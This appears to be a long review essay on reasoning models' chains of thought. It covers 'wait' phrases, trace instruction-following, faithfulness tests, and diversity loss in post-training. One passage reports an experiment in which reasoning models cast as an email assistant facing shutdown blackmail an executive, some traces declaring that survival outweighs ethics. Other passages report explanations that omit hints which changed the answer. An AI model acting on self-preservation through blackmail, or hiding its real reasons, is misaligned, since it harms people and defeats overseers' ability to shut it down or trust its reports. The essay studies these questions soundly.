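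One editing prompt told the model to work three to six mistakes into a correct solution and make their discovery seem natural. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) similarly instructs the model to reach a specific wrong number, notice that it can't be right, retract it and start again. The result reads like someone abandoning a failed approach, although the model was told to include the failure. The same paper warns that pushing harder for a style can make the answer less likely to be correct.

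The experiment is limited evidence about prompting because it measures what a second model learned from the solutions, not how many problems the first model solved because of the prompt. QwQ is also better at mathematics than the model that received the prompt, so its solutions differ in more than their structure. Another comparison tests prompting more directly, and there even real samples of the desired reasoning did little when the model was only given them to imitate. With 20 QwQ solutions in the prompt as examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 9.6 per cent of the problems, while the base model solved 17.1 per cent after training on the same 20.

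The oddest result is that the human solutions worked so badly. Du and colleagues had told the writers, who were former competition contestants, to record their thinking in detail without copying the style of reasoning models. Later versions added headings such as "But wait...", then simplified special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of these changes raised single-attempt accuracy above the first version's.

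The researchers suspect that the human-written text was too inconsistent for the model to learn from, because several people wrote it in several styles. *Shape of Thought* offers a related explanation for a similar finding, proposing that text written by models is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the learner would produce itself. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, small models likewise learned less from a stronger model's polished solutions than from their own, apparently because the style was unfamiliar. These findings mean that a reasoning model's "human-like" text, hesitations included, is not much like a record of human thought, but they don't suggest that people reason badly.

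### Taking the word "wait" away

If the phrases matter so little in training, a model should also be able to answer without them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They made words such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify" practically impossible for the model to generate, so it had to continue with something else.

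On AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 68.0 per cent for QwQ-32B and from 59.3 to 62.7 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but fell from 66.7 to 64.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Changes this small may well be noise. Across three competitions, the text became 13 to 31 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell more on some visual tasks, including one where Kimi-VL dropped from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent.

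Some checks remained even with the words banned. In one solution, Qwen3-32B still identified and rejected a false root. Wang and colleagues think that the ban mainly removes unnecessary checks.

A model can even learn to solve far more problems without starting to use human-sounding phrases. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. "Hmm" and "let me check" didn't replace it. Models mostly acquire "wait" from training data that already contains reasoning traces, so its presence is better evidence of what was in the training data than of how well a model reasons.

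The word isn't empty, though. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 7B the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error planted in it, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning it appeared after 47.1 per cent of the errors and 19.9 per cent of the correct beginnings. Afterwards the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. They summarise the difference with a measure from signal detection,

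d′ = z(share after errors) − z(share after correct steps)

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A word that appeared equally often in both cases would score 0. The score for "wait" rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word became a better sign of an error.

"Wait" is still a weak sign of an error when errors are rare. If one step in 20 is wrong and these rates hold, 0.05 × 0.737 = 3.7 per cent of all steps are wrong and followed by "wait", while 0.95 × 0.254 = 24.1 per cent are correct and followed by "wait". Only about 13 per cent of the "waits" would then come after an error.

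Counting actual revisions instead of words is difficult. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from before and after the training. By the experts' labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent. Two language models judged the same sentences, and by one model's labels the share fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent.

### How often a second look changes the answer

Even a genuine check may leave the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters (2025)* examines what eight reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. More than 90 per cent of the later reflections kept that answer, and mostly under 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. A check hasn't failed if it confirms a correct answer, but many of these checks confirmed wrong answers. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

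d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, reach a similar conclusion from over a million traces. Changes of strategy in the middle of a trace were rare, didn't become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. When the researchers themselves triggered a change of course at moments of high uncertainty, however, accuracy reliably rose. This suggests that reconsidering can help, but that models don't do it at the right moments.

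Failed attempts do seem to affect what a model writes next. In *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations (2026)*, the kind of reasoning changed, such as from derivation to exploration, after 36.7 per cent of failed attempts, compared with 11.8 per cent of comparable points without a failure. This is a broader change than a new strategy, which may be why it looks much more common than the shifts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted. The figures also don't show that the new direction was any better.

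### Changing style and structure separately

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged reasoning traces in different ways before training models on them. The models still improved greatly when the traces had wrong answers or corrupted digits, but they improved less, or got worse, when steps were shuffled or deleted. A shuffled trace still contains all its words, including "wait", but a check may now come before the calculation it was supposed to test. This fits the result that models learned equally well from QwQ's solutions when the final answers were wrong or when the stock phrases were removed.

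Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, seem to disagree, but much of the disagreement is over the word "style", which they use for patterns of structure as well as vocabulary. They built synthetic traces that copied the style of successful reasoning, and models trained on these did about as well as models trained on real traces. Performance increased even when they altered the synthetic traces to lead to wrong answers, which is evidence against the idea that a model must learn from valid reasoning to improve.

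A model can learn to write long reasoning without learning which problems need it. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compares reasoning models with student models trained on their traces. The reasoning models put more effort into problems that people find harder (a correlation of 0.64), but the students copied the length of the traces without this pattern.

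## Instructions aimed at the reasoning trace itself

A user can ask for a different kind of trace, but the model may not comply. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 for 10 + 5 and told it to use fewer than five words when reasoning. The model accurately restated the limit in its first sentence, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which already exceeded it, and then continued reasoning. Its final answer, 15, was correct.

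### Why the trace may ignore what the answer follows

The likely cause is that reinforcement learning for reasoning usually scores only the answer. When the answer is right, training makes the trace that led to it more probable, whatever that trace looks like. Suppose a prompt asks for reasoning in Spanish, and the model solves the problem 80 per cent of the time whether it reasons in Spanish or English. Both kinds of trace earn the same average reward, so the reward doesn't favour Spanish. If English traces succeed slightly more often, training favours English despite the instruction.

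Developers train models to follow instructions in their replies, where answering in English is an obvious failure if the user asked for Spanish. The reasoning trace gets little of this correction and keeps habits from earlier training, such as the "wait" that Kou and colleagues attributed mostly to training data. Kwon and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that developers reward checkable answers on a large scale and pay little attention to the traces.

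### Six rules for a trace

Kwon and colleagues built a test of 300 questions, from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and doctoral-level science. Each question came with one of six instructions about the reasoning:

- use only a named language, such as Hindi or Arabic;
- stay under a given number of words;
- end with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI";
- wrap the reasoning in JSON, a format that programs can read;
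- write everything in capital letters;
- use no commas.

Software marked each trace as a pass or a fail. All six models had open weights, because the companies behind the leading closed models didn't release the traces the test needed. The models were GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. For comparison, the researchers also told each model to write out its reasoning in the reply and applied the same instructions there.

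On average, 15.6 per cent of traces followed the instruction, compared with 57.3 per cent of replies. The best model, Qwen3-235B, followed it in 25.0 per cent of its traces and 78.7 per cent of its replies. (The paper's abstract puts the best score for traces below 25 per cent, because of either rounding or a small error.) GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75 per cent of its replies, but none of the six models ever followed it in a trace, and none wrote a trace entirely in capitals.

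Even the low scores for traces include some instructions that models met by chance. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, so a model that always reasons in English would pass 27 per cent of them. The lowest language score was just above that. The researchers also set the 53 word limits so that about a fifth of traces would meet them without any instruction. They based the limits on GPT-OSS-120B, which usually wrote the shortest traces, so the one-fifth estimate fits that model best. If GPT-OSS-120B ignored every instruction and reasoned in English, it would still pass about (14 + 0.2 × 53)/300, or 8 per cent of the test.

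DeepSeek-R1, however, followed every language instruction, which chance would not explain. At least some models can evidently follow some instructions about the form of their reasoning traces.

The word "reasoning" in the prompt is also ambiguous, since a user might mean the explanation in the reply. Together AI's *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), a post about the same benchmark, shows three traces for a geometry problem that the models were told to work through in Spanish. GLM-4.5-Air reasoned in Spanish. The distilled DeepSeek model began "Okay, so I have this problem" and continued in English. GPT-OSS-120B worked out the angle in English, then wrote, still in English, that it should now produce Spanish reasoning followed by the answer. If "reasoning" meant the explanation in the reply, the model was preparing to comply.

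Kwon and colleagues tried to rule out this ambiguity with a second prompt, which named the markers that enclose the trace and told the model to put its reasoning between them. Compliance didn't change significantly. However, they ran this check on GLM-4.5-Air and two distilled DeepSeek models but not on either GPT-OSS model, so some of GPT-OSS-120B's failures may still be misunderstandings about where the instruction applied.

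*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a larger evaluation from 2026, also found traces harder to direct than answers.

### Harder problems, longer traces

The traces followed instructions less often on harder questions. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy and compliance across the five sources of questions. The two were positively correlated in all six models, with an average coefficient of 0.78.

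Each of these correlations is based on only five points. For Qwen3-235B, whose correlation was 0.86, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.99. All six correlations were positive, which is harder to dismiss, but the results aren't independent because the models all answered the same questions.

Part of the decline may be due to length, since hard problems produce longer traces, which give the model more chances to break the instruction. If every sentence had a 1 per cent chance of containing a forbidden comma, a trace of 20 sentences would pass 82 per cent of the time and one of 200 sentences only 13 per cent. When the researchers adjusted for length, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1. It stayed at 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B, so length can't fully explain the decline for every model.

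### Does reasoning training cost obedience?

Reasoning models follow instructions better in their replies than in their reasoning traces, but they still often fail. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with added instructions. The 15 instructions resemble those in ReasonIF but apply to the response, such as including a keyword, using an exact number of bullet points or avoiding capital letters. A third of the prompts contained one instruction, a third two and a third three. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions in 50.7 per cent of prompts.

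In the scores that Fu and colleagues published, models that were better at mathematics were mostly better at following instructions too. The share of problems a model solved without added instructions had a correlation of about 0.77 with the share of prompts on which it followed all of them. Fu and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between reasoning ability and instruction following, but their comparison between models doesn't show one.

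Comparing a model before and after reasoning training shows the tension. The table gives IFEval scores for three ordinary models and for reasoning models trained from them. IFEval is a general test of how well models follow simple instructions that software can check.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model trained from it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4% | 78.7% |
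| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0% | 57.1% |

Fu and colleagues also trained four small Qwen models, each in three ways: on reasoning traces from a stronger model, on those traces followed by reinforcement learning, and by reinforcement learning alone. Compliance on MathIF fell in all twelve cases. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B trained on traces followed by reinforcement learning, whose average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6 to 32.8 per cent while its compliance fell from 16.0 to 7.6 per cent. The other three models complied with only two to nine fewer prompts out of 420, but they had followed few instructions before this training.

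These declines don't prove that reasoning itself is to blame, because weeks of training on nothing but mathematics or code might weaken a model's other skills, whether or not the training text contained long reasoning. *When Thinking Fails*, a study of more than 20 models, helps address this objection by testing prompts that ask for a chain of thought. It reports consistent drops in instruction following on two benchmarks. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) makes a still cleaner comparison by turning built-in thinking on and off in Qwen3 models, with the same weights and prompts, and examines which kinds of instruction fail in each mode. As its title indicates, thinking isn't always harmful.

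The length of the trace seems to affect compliance in the answer as well as in the trace itself. In three models that Fu and colleagues examined, compliance declined as the trace grew longer. Because harder problems tend to come with longer traces, Fu and colleagues also lengthened traces artificially by adding the word "Wait" whenever a small distilled DeepSeek model was about to stop reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer instructions the model followed on easy arithmetic problems. They suggest that the instruction loses influence because a long trace puts too much text between it and the answer.

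Instructions about form, such as requests for bullet points or lower-case letters, also changed how many problems the models solved, even though they were unrelated to the mathematics. When the prompts included these instructions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 72.6 to 70.0 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's fell from 59.8 to 36.4 per cent.

### The first word of a trace

A pass-or-fail score can't detect an instruction that makes compliance only slightly more likely. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, looked for this effect at the very start of the trace. They compared openings with and without instructions to write in capitals, swap certain letters for digits, reason in Spanish, or avoid a given word.

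| Model | Commonest opening | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | "Okay" | 99.89% | 99.40% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | "Okay" | 99.52% | 98.48% |
| GLM-5.2 | "The question" | 77.7% | 30.0% |

The figures for Qwen and OLMo are the probabilities the models assigned to the word. GLM's provider doesn't release those probabilities, so GLM's figures are shares of the traces the researchers sampled.

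GLM-5.2's openings already varied without an instruction, and they changed visibly when the prompt contained one. Qwen and OLMo show extreme mode collapse, at least in their first word. Someone who drew 20 traces from Qwen with an instruction in the prompt would see all 20 begin with "Okay" about 89 per cent of the time, and would naturally conclude that the instruction had done nothing.

The probabilities did change slightly, however. Without an instruction, all openings other than "Okay" and "Alright" had a combined probability below 0.01 per cent in both models. With an instruction, "Alright" had 0.44 per cent in Qwen and 1.29 per cent in OLMo, and the other openings rose at least fifteenfold, to about 0.16 and 0.23 per cent.

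Some of that growth could have gone to openings that, like "Okay", break the instruction. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore measured compliant openings directly in Qwen and OLMo. They reused the instructions about capitals and digits and added two others, one to begin each sentence with a set marker and one to number the sentences. Under the capitals instruction, "OKAY" would comply but "Okay" would not. They took traces that had failed, found the first token that broke the rule, which was always the opening token, and computed the model's probabilities at that point with and without the instruction in the prompt.

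The instruction raised the average probability of a compliant opening for every pairing of model and instruction, but always to less than 0.25 per cent, or one attempt in 400. The old opening remained so likely that the model almost never wrote a different one. The effect is of no practical use to someone who wants capitals, but it means researchers can't conclude from an unchanged opening that an instruction had no effect.

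The later words may also change, since their probabilities depend on the prompt too. Suppose, for illustration, that all of a model's traces begin with "Okay", but a request for exactness raises from 40 to 80 per cent the chance that the next sentence computes an expected value. The first word would stay the same, but the method would change in many traces.

### From layout to method

The instructions in these experiments concern language, capitals, punctuation, layout, length and particular words. The experiments don't test instructions to reason like a human or with mathematical exactness. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge leaving out requests with no clear test of success, such as a request for an academic tone. Software can't check a trace for human-like reasoning as easily as it can check for a comma.

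The results might therefore not carry over to instructions to reason like a human or to be mathematically exact. A model can ignore a request to write its trace in capitals without making its answer less likely to be right. A request to calculate an expected value concerns the steps that lead to the answer, and training shapes those steps when they affect whether the answer is correct. If this explanation is right, an exactness instruction should change a trace more readily than a request to sound human, which resembles the request for capitals. This is a guess, and none of these experiments tests it.

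The DeepSeek-R1 trace from Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game is a hint that a request to be human can affect the reasoning trace, but it is only one trace, and the instruction concerned the whole response. A proper test would give a reasoning model the same problems with each kind of instruction, ignore the opening "Okay", and count how often the traces contain calculations and how often they consider what a person would do.

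## Whether the changed reasoning produces the changed answer

If a model told to be exact writes more calculations in its reasoning trace and gives answers closer to the mathematically exact ones, the calculations may have changed the answers. But the instruction could also have changed the answers directly, so that the calculations only justify choices the model would have made without them. Both effects could also contribute.

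An instruction can act around the reasoning even when the reasoning comes first, because a model computes each word of its answer from all the preceding text, including the prompt. If *a* is an answer and *r* is a chain of thought, the chance of *a* under a prompt *x* is

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

summed over every chain of thought the model might write. A new instruction can change p(r | x), the reasoning the model tends to write. It can also change p(a | x, r), the answer the model gives once that reasoning is on the page.

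### Swapping the prompt but keeping the steps

Take the imaginary model that recommends the sure 500 dollars 95 times in 100 under the human-like prompt and 70 times under the exactness prompt. A researcher could copy the reasoning it wrote under the human-like prompt, paste it under the exactness prompt, and let the model answer. If the model still recommends the sure money 95 times, the reasoning carries the whole 25-point effect. If it does so only 70 times, the whole effect goes around the reasoning. At 90, the reasoning carries 20 of the 25 points. (Swapping in the other direction may give a different split, because the prompt can also affect how closely the model follows what it has written.)

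In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments of this kind. In one, they kept the written steps and added a wrong suggestion to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect answer. In the other, they kept the prompt and replaced the steps with random ones. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and task | Unchanged | Random steps | Wrong suggestion |
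|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4, school word problems | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6% | 27.8% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0% | 65.2% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition problems | 96.2% | 85.8% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 needed its written steps to multiply, but it added correctly whatever the steps contained. For addition, the prompt affected the answer directly, not through the steps.

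DeepSeek-R1's answers depended on the reasoning steps in all six tasks, and a wrong suggestion hardly affected them. The researchers found that reinforcement learning brought models closer to this pattern, which they consider ideal. I would judge the addition result less favorably, because a model that can add but follows random steps to a wrong total is relying on its reasoning too much.

The researchers also replaced DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace with random text, which lowered the model's accuracy by at most 1.5 points. They left the steps in the reply in place, and the model can take the answer from those steps. The trace may still matter, because it may have produced them.

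*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from experiments that replaced the internal activity accompanying a model's reasoning text and measured how much performance fell. In some cases, plausible-looking reasoning text had almost no influence of its own. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on the text more than larger models without such tuning.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

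*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a feature of the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. For example, worked examples whose correct answers all have the same letter can bias a model toward that letter. In their explanations, the models gave other reasons for the biased answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got the same result with three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They added a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to that option. In every setting, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought didn't mention the hint.

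But a hint can affect the reasoning without appearing in it. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. The answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent of cases for Llama 3.2 3B with one type of hint. In those cases, the reasoning text had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

They also argue that many of the omissions are just incompleteness, because a model that leaves out the hint in one reply may mention it in another. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had almost a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the hint, that chance would need to be only 13 per cent to produce this figure, so someone who reads one reply would usually see no mention of it. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting,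 extra attempts made little difference.

A more direct test is to move the reasoning to a prompt without the hint. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint at a wrong answer raised the share of replies choosing that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on. From each point, they had the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

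The model gave the suggested answer more often as the researchers pasted in more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. This suggests that the hint had biased many small decisions along the way, such as which fact to recall. A rise only at the end would prove little, because the last few sentences of a trace often state the answer. The word "wait" also appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Because the researchers selected traces that had ended in the suggested answer, the experiment shows that a hint can work through the reasoning, but not how much of its effect usually comes about that way.

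In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. Each résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested either a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning about such decisions, but differences in what they did mention, such as whether the applicant seemed overqualified, accounted for an estimated 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions on average across eight résumés. The link was statistically significant for five of them. Unlike the "analytical" labels in the investor experiment, these sentences came before the decision, but the estimate is still a correlation because the researchers didn't control which sentences appeared.

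### Reasons that make little difference

Another way to test a stated reason is to change the situation so that the reason no longer applies. In the money request game, GPT-4 said it asked for 19 partly because a much lower request would reduce its guaranteed payment. Yet it also asked for 19 in the costless variant, where going below 19 does not reduce that payment. Gao and colleagues call this an inconsistency between what the model claims and what it does.

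The mismatch is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4's explanation also included that other players are likely to ask for 20, which still favours 19 in the variant. GPT-4 may have written the reason after making the choice, as in the investor experiment, since the prompt requested both together and the sample answers in a related test put the number first.

Macar and colleagues tested stated reasons by removing them. Four reasoning models played an email assistant that was about to be shut down and had the means to blackmail the executive responsible. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers deleted these sentences and regenerated the text until the thought no longer appeared, because a model may express the same thought again later.

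Removing the declarations about survival took only a few attempts and barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, even though a reader would probably have taken those declarations for the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

### Changing one step

If a model uses a calculation, an error in the calculation should carry through to its answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. For example, they changed a number or asserted that a wrong option was clearly right. The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer, which they count as following the error.

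| Model | School word problems | General knowledge exam | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for them. On the easy word problems, the altered step usually didn't affect the answer. The kind of alteration doesn't explain this difference, because Gemma followed changed numbers in 64.5 per cent of cases on a set of long arithmetic problems.

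The figure for hard reasoning tasks is probably too high. Two people who read a random sample of Gemma's continuations judged that it had followed the error in 24 per cent of those tasks, compared with 44 per cent by the paper's own labels. They found 15 per cent for the exam and zero for the word problems, so the order stayed the same. Jia and Mu consider the exam their cleanest evidence because all its questions have the same format. Gemma followed errors in 7.5 per cent of the exam's high-school psychology cases and 53.7 per cent of its global facts cases.

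A model that recovers from an error may still have used its reasoning, because it can redo the calculation from the question and the earlier steps. The researchers also couldn't reliably separate silent recovery from open correction. The share of recoveries counted as silent ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on the instructions they gave the model that judged the replies.

The distilled DeepSeek model seldom followed errors, whereas the full DeepSeek-R1 depended heavily on its reasoning steps in Fu, Bao and colleagues' experiment. These results are compatible because a model may repair one bad step if it can keep writing, but not if it must answer from a complete set of random steps. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning for the repairs, although the small distilled model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output.

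Artificial edits can also make reasoning look less important than it is. In the blackmail experiment, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences hardly changed the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether.

### Right answers with invalid steps

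Most researchers can't check a whole chain of thought mechanically, because it is in ordinary language. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this by using artificial school mathematics problems. In one, the model has to work out how many organs there are in a salt marsh from facts about the marsh's manatees and the organs in each manatee. All numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 = 16.

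A program checked that every step used only quantities already defined, that they were the right ones for that step, that the arithmetic was correct, and that the last step calculated what the question asked for. The models were GPT-2-style networks with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers trained them from scratch on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

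| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column is a share of the correct answers, so at 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers came with invalid steps. Arithmetic errors were not the reason for any of the 750. About half had a fault that a reader could find only by comparing the steps with the problem.

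In many of these 750 cases, the model may have followed its written steps rather than getting the answer some other way, because anyone who followed those steps exactly would also get the right answer. In 234 cases, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value. For example, a model might add the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of salivary glands per manatee when both are 21. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the effect of the error. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values.

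The program couldn't read another 352 solutions, which doesn't reveal what produced their answers either. Puduppully and colleagues state that they didn't measure whether the steps caused the answers. They did establish that a correct answer is poor evidence of valid reasoning once problems are harder than those in training.

### When the steps are necessary

The same researchers also trained some models on damaged solutions and others on answers alone. The comparison between these models is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning. The table shows the share of correct answers by number of operations.

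| Training solutions | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30 per cent of sentences scrambled | 100% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Steps from a different problem | 96.5% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No steps | 98.2% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

With five operations, a model that wrote no steps did almost as well as one that wrote valid steps. With 15, the model that wrote valid steps got 98.8 per cent right and the one that wrote none got 24.7 per cent, not far above the roughly 15 per cent it could have scored by always answering zero. A model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next token. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue from them, which matters more as the problem gets longer.

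These models were trained differently, so the table doesn't show what happens when a trained model loses its reasoning steps. GPT-4's sharp drop in multiplication performance with random steps comes closer to showing this, but random steps can mislead a model as well as deprive it of useful ones.

A model may need its written steps to reach the right answer even when those steps are unreadable. Models trained on partly scrambled solutions wrote scrambled text, and none of their solutions passed the checker. But on problems with 15 operations, they got three times as many answers right as models that wrote no steps. Steps from a different problem looked like good mathematics but led to fewer right answers than writing no steps.

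### Calculations and appeals to intuition

The same tests would work on the two instructions. Suppose a model told to be exact compares a sure 500 dollars with a 50% chance of 1,200 dollars, writes that 0.5 × 1,200 = 600, and recommends the gamble. A researcher could change the 600 to 400 and let the model continue from there. If it now recommends the sure money, its recommendation depended on the calculation. If it still recommends the gamble, either the calculation didn't affect the recommendation or the model corrected the error without writing the correction.

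When asked for a human-like answer, the model might write that most people would take the sure money, and recommend taking it. The researcher could then replace that sentence with one saying that most people would gamble. If the advice stays the same, the appeal to human intuition probably had little effect on it. It would be better to take the replacement from another of the model's own replies than to write it by hand, because handwritten sentences had little effect in the blackmail experiment.

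None of these experiments compared the two instructions in this way, so any prediction is partly a guess. A current model can easily do one multiplication, so it may write the step down without needing it. It would probably need written steps for a gamble with a dozen outcomes and a logarithmic utility function. A model has less need to write out an appeal to intuition, which involves no long calculation. The appeal could still affect the advice, as comments that an applicant was overqualified affected interview decisions.

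A model can also include a calculation because similar problems in its training called for one. In Puduppully and colleagues' training problems, the question always asked for the last quantity that could be calculated. When they asked about an earlier quantity in a set of problems with more irrelevant facts, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity the question would normally have asked for. A model trained on many textbook gambles might likewise compute an expected value whether or not it uses the result.

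In the original 500-dollar choice, the options have equal averages. If an instruction to be exact changes the model's recommendation there, something other than the averages must cause the change, such as a sentence about risk or the direct influence of the prompt.

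## Why wording still moves models whose outputs look alike

In the experiments on dividing money, several models made nearly the same offer each time they were given the same prompt, but a very different one when the prompt changed. Consistent answers to one prompt don't show that rewording it will have little effect, because the spread of answers within a prompt and the shift between prompts are separate quantities. A formula from information theory adds them together.

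Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a reply before seeing it. If a model answers A with probability p and otherwise answers B, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when A and B are equally likely. Now suppose a researcher picks a prompt X at random and samples one reply Y. The total variety splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

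H(Y | X), the within-prompt spread, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the prompt is known. The mutual information, I(X; Y), is how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about Y, and it measures the between-prompt shift.

For example, a model might answer A 95 per cent of the time and B 5 per cent under one prompt, and the reverse under a second, equally likely prompt. The spread under either prompt is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits. Across both prompts, A and B are equally common, so the total is 1 bit and the shift is the remaining 0.71 bits. Most of the variety therefore comes from the wording, even though someone who uses only one prompt sees the same answer 19 times in 20.

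Real models come close to both extremes. GPT-4.1 always split the money fairly under one personality profile and never under another, so its answers didn't vary within a profile, but changing the profile shifted them by a full bit. GPT-4 asked for 19 in the number game whether the prompt called it human or rational, so its answers didn't vary within or between prompts.

### Where the variety goes

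A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training stages, called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other, and reinforcement learning may follow.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the outputs were at each of these stages in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and intermediate versions. They compared three lines of training that start from the same base model. The Think line produces a reasoning model, and its fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly and was trained on data from a broader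 mix of sources. The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

The researchers tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story-writing, and sampled 16 replies to each prompt. To measure semantic diversity, they converted every reply into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and averaged the distances between replies to the same prompt. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

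| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

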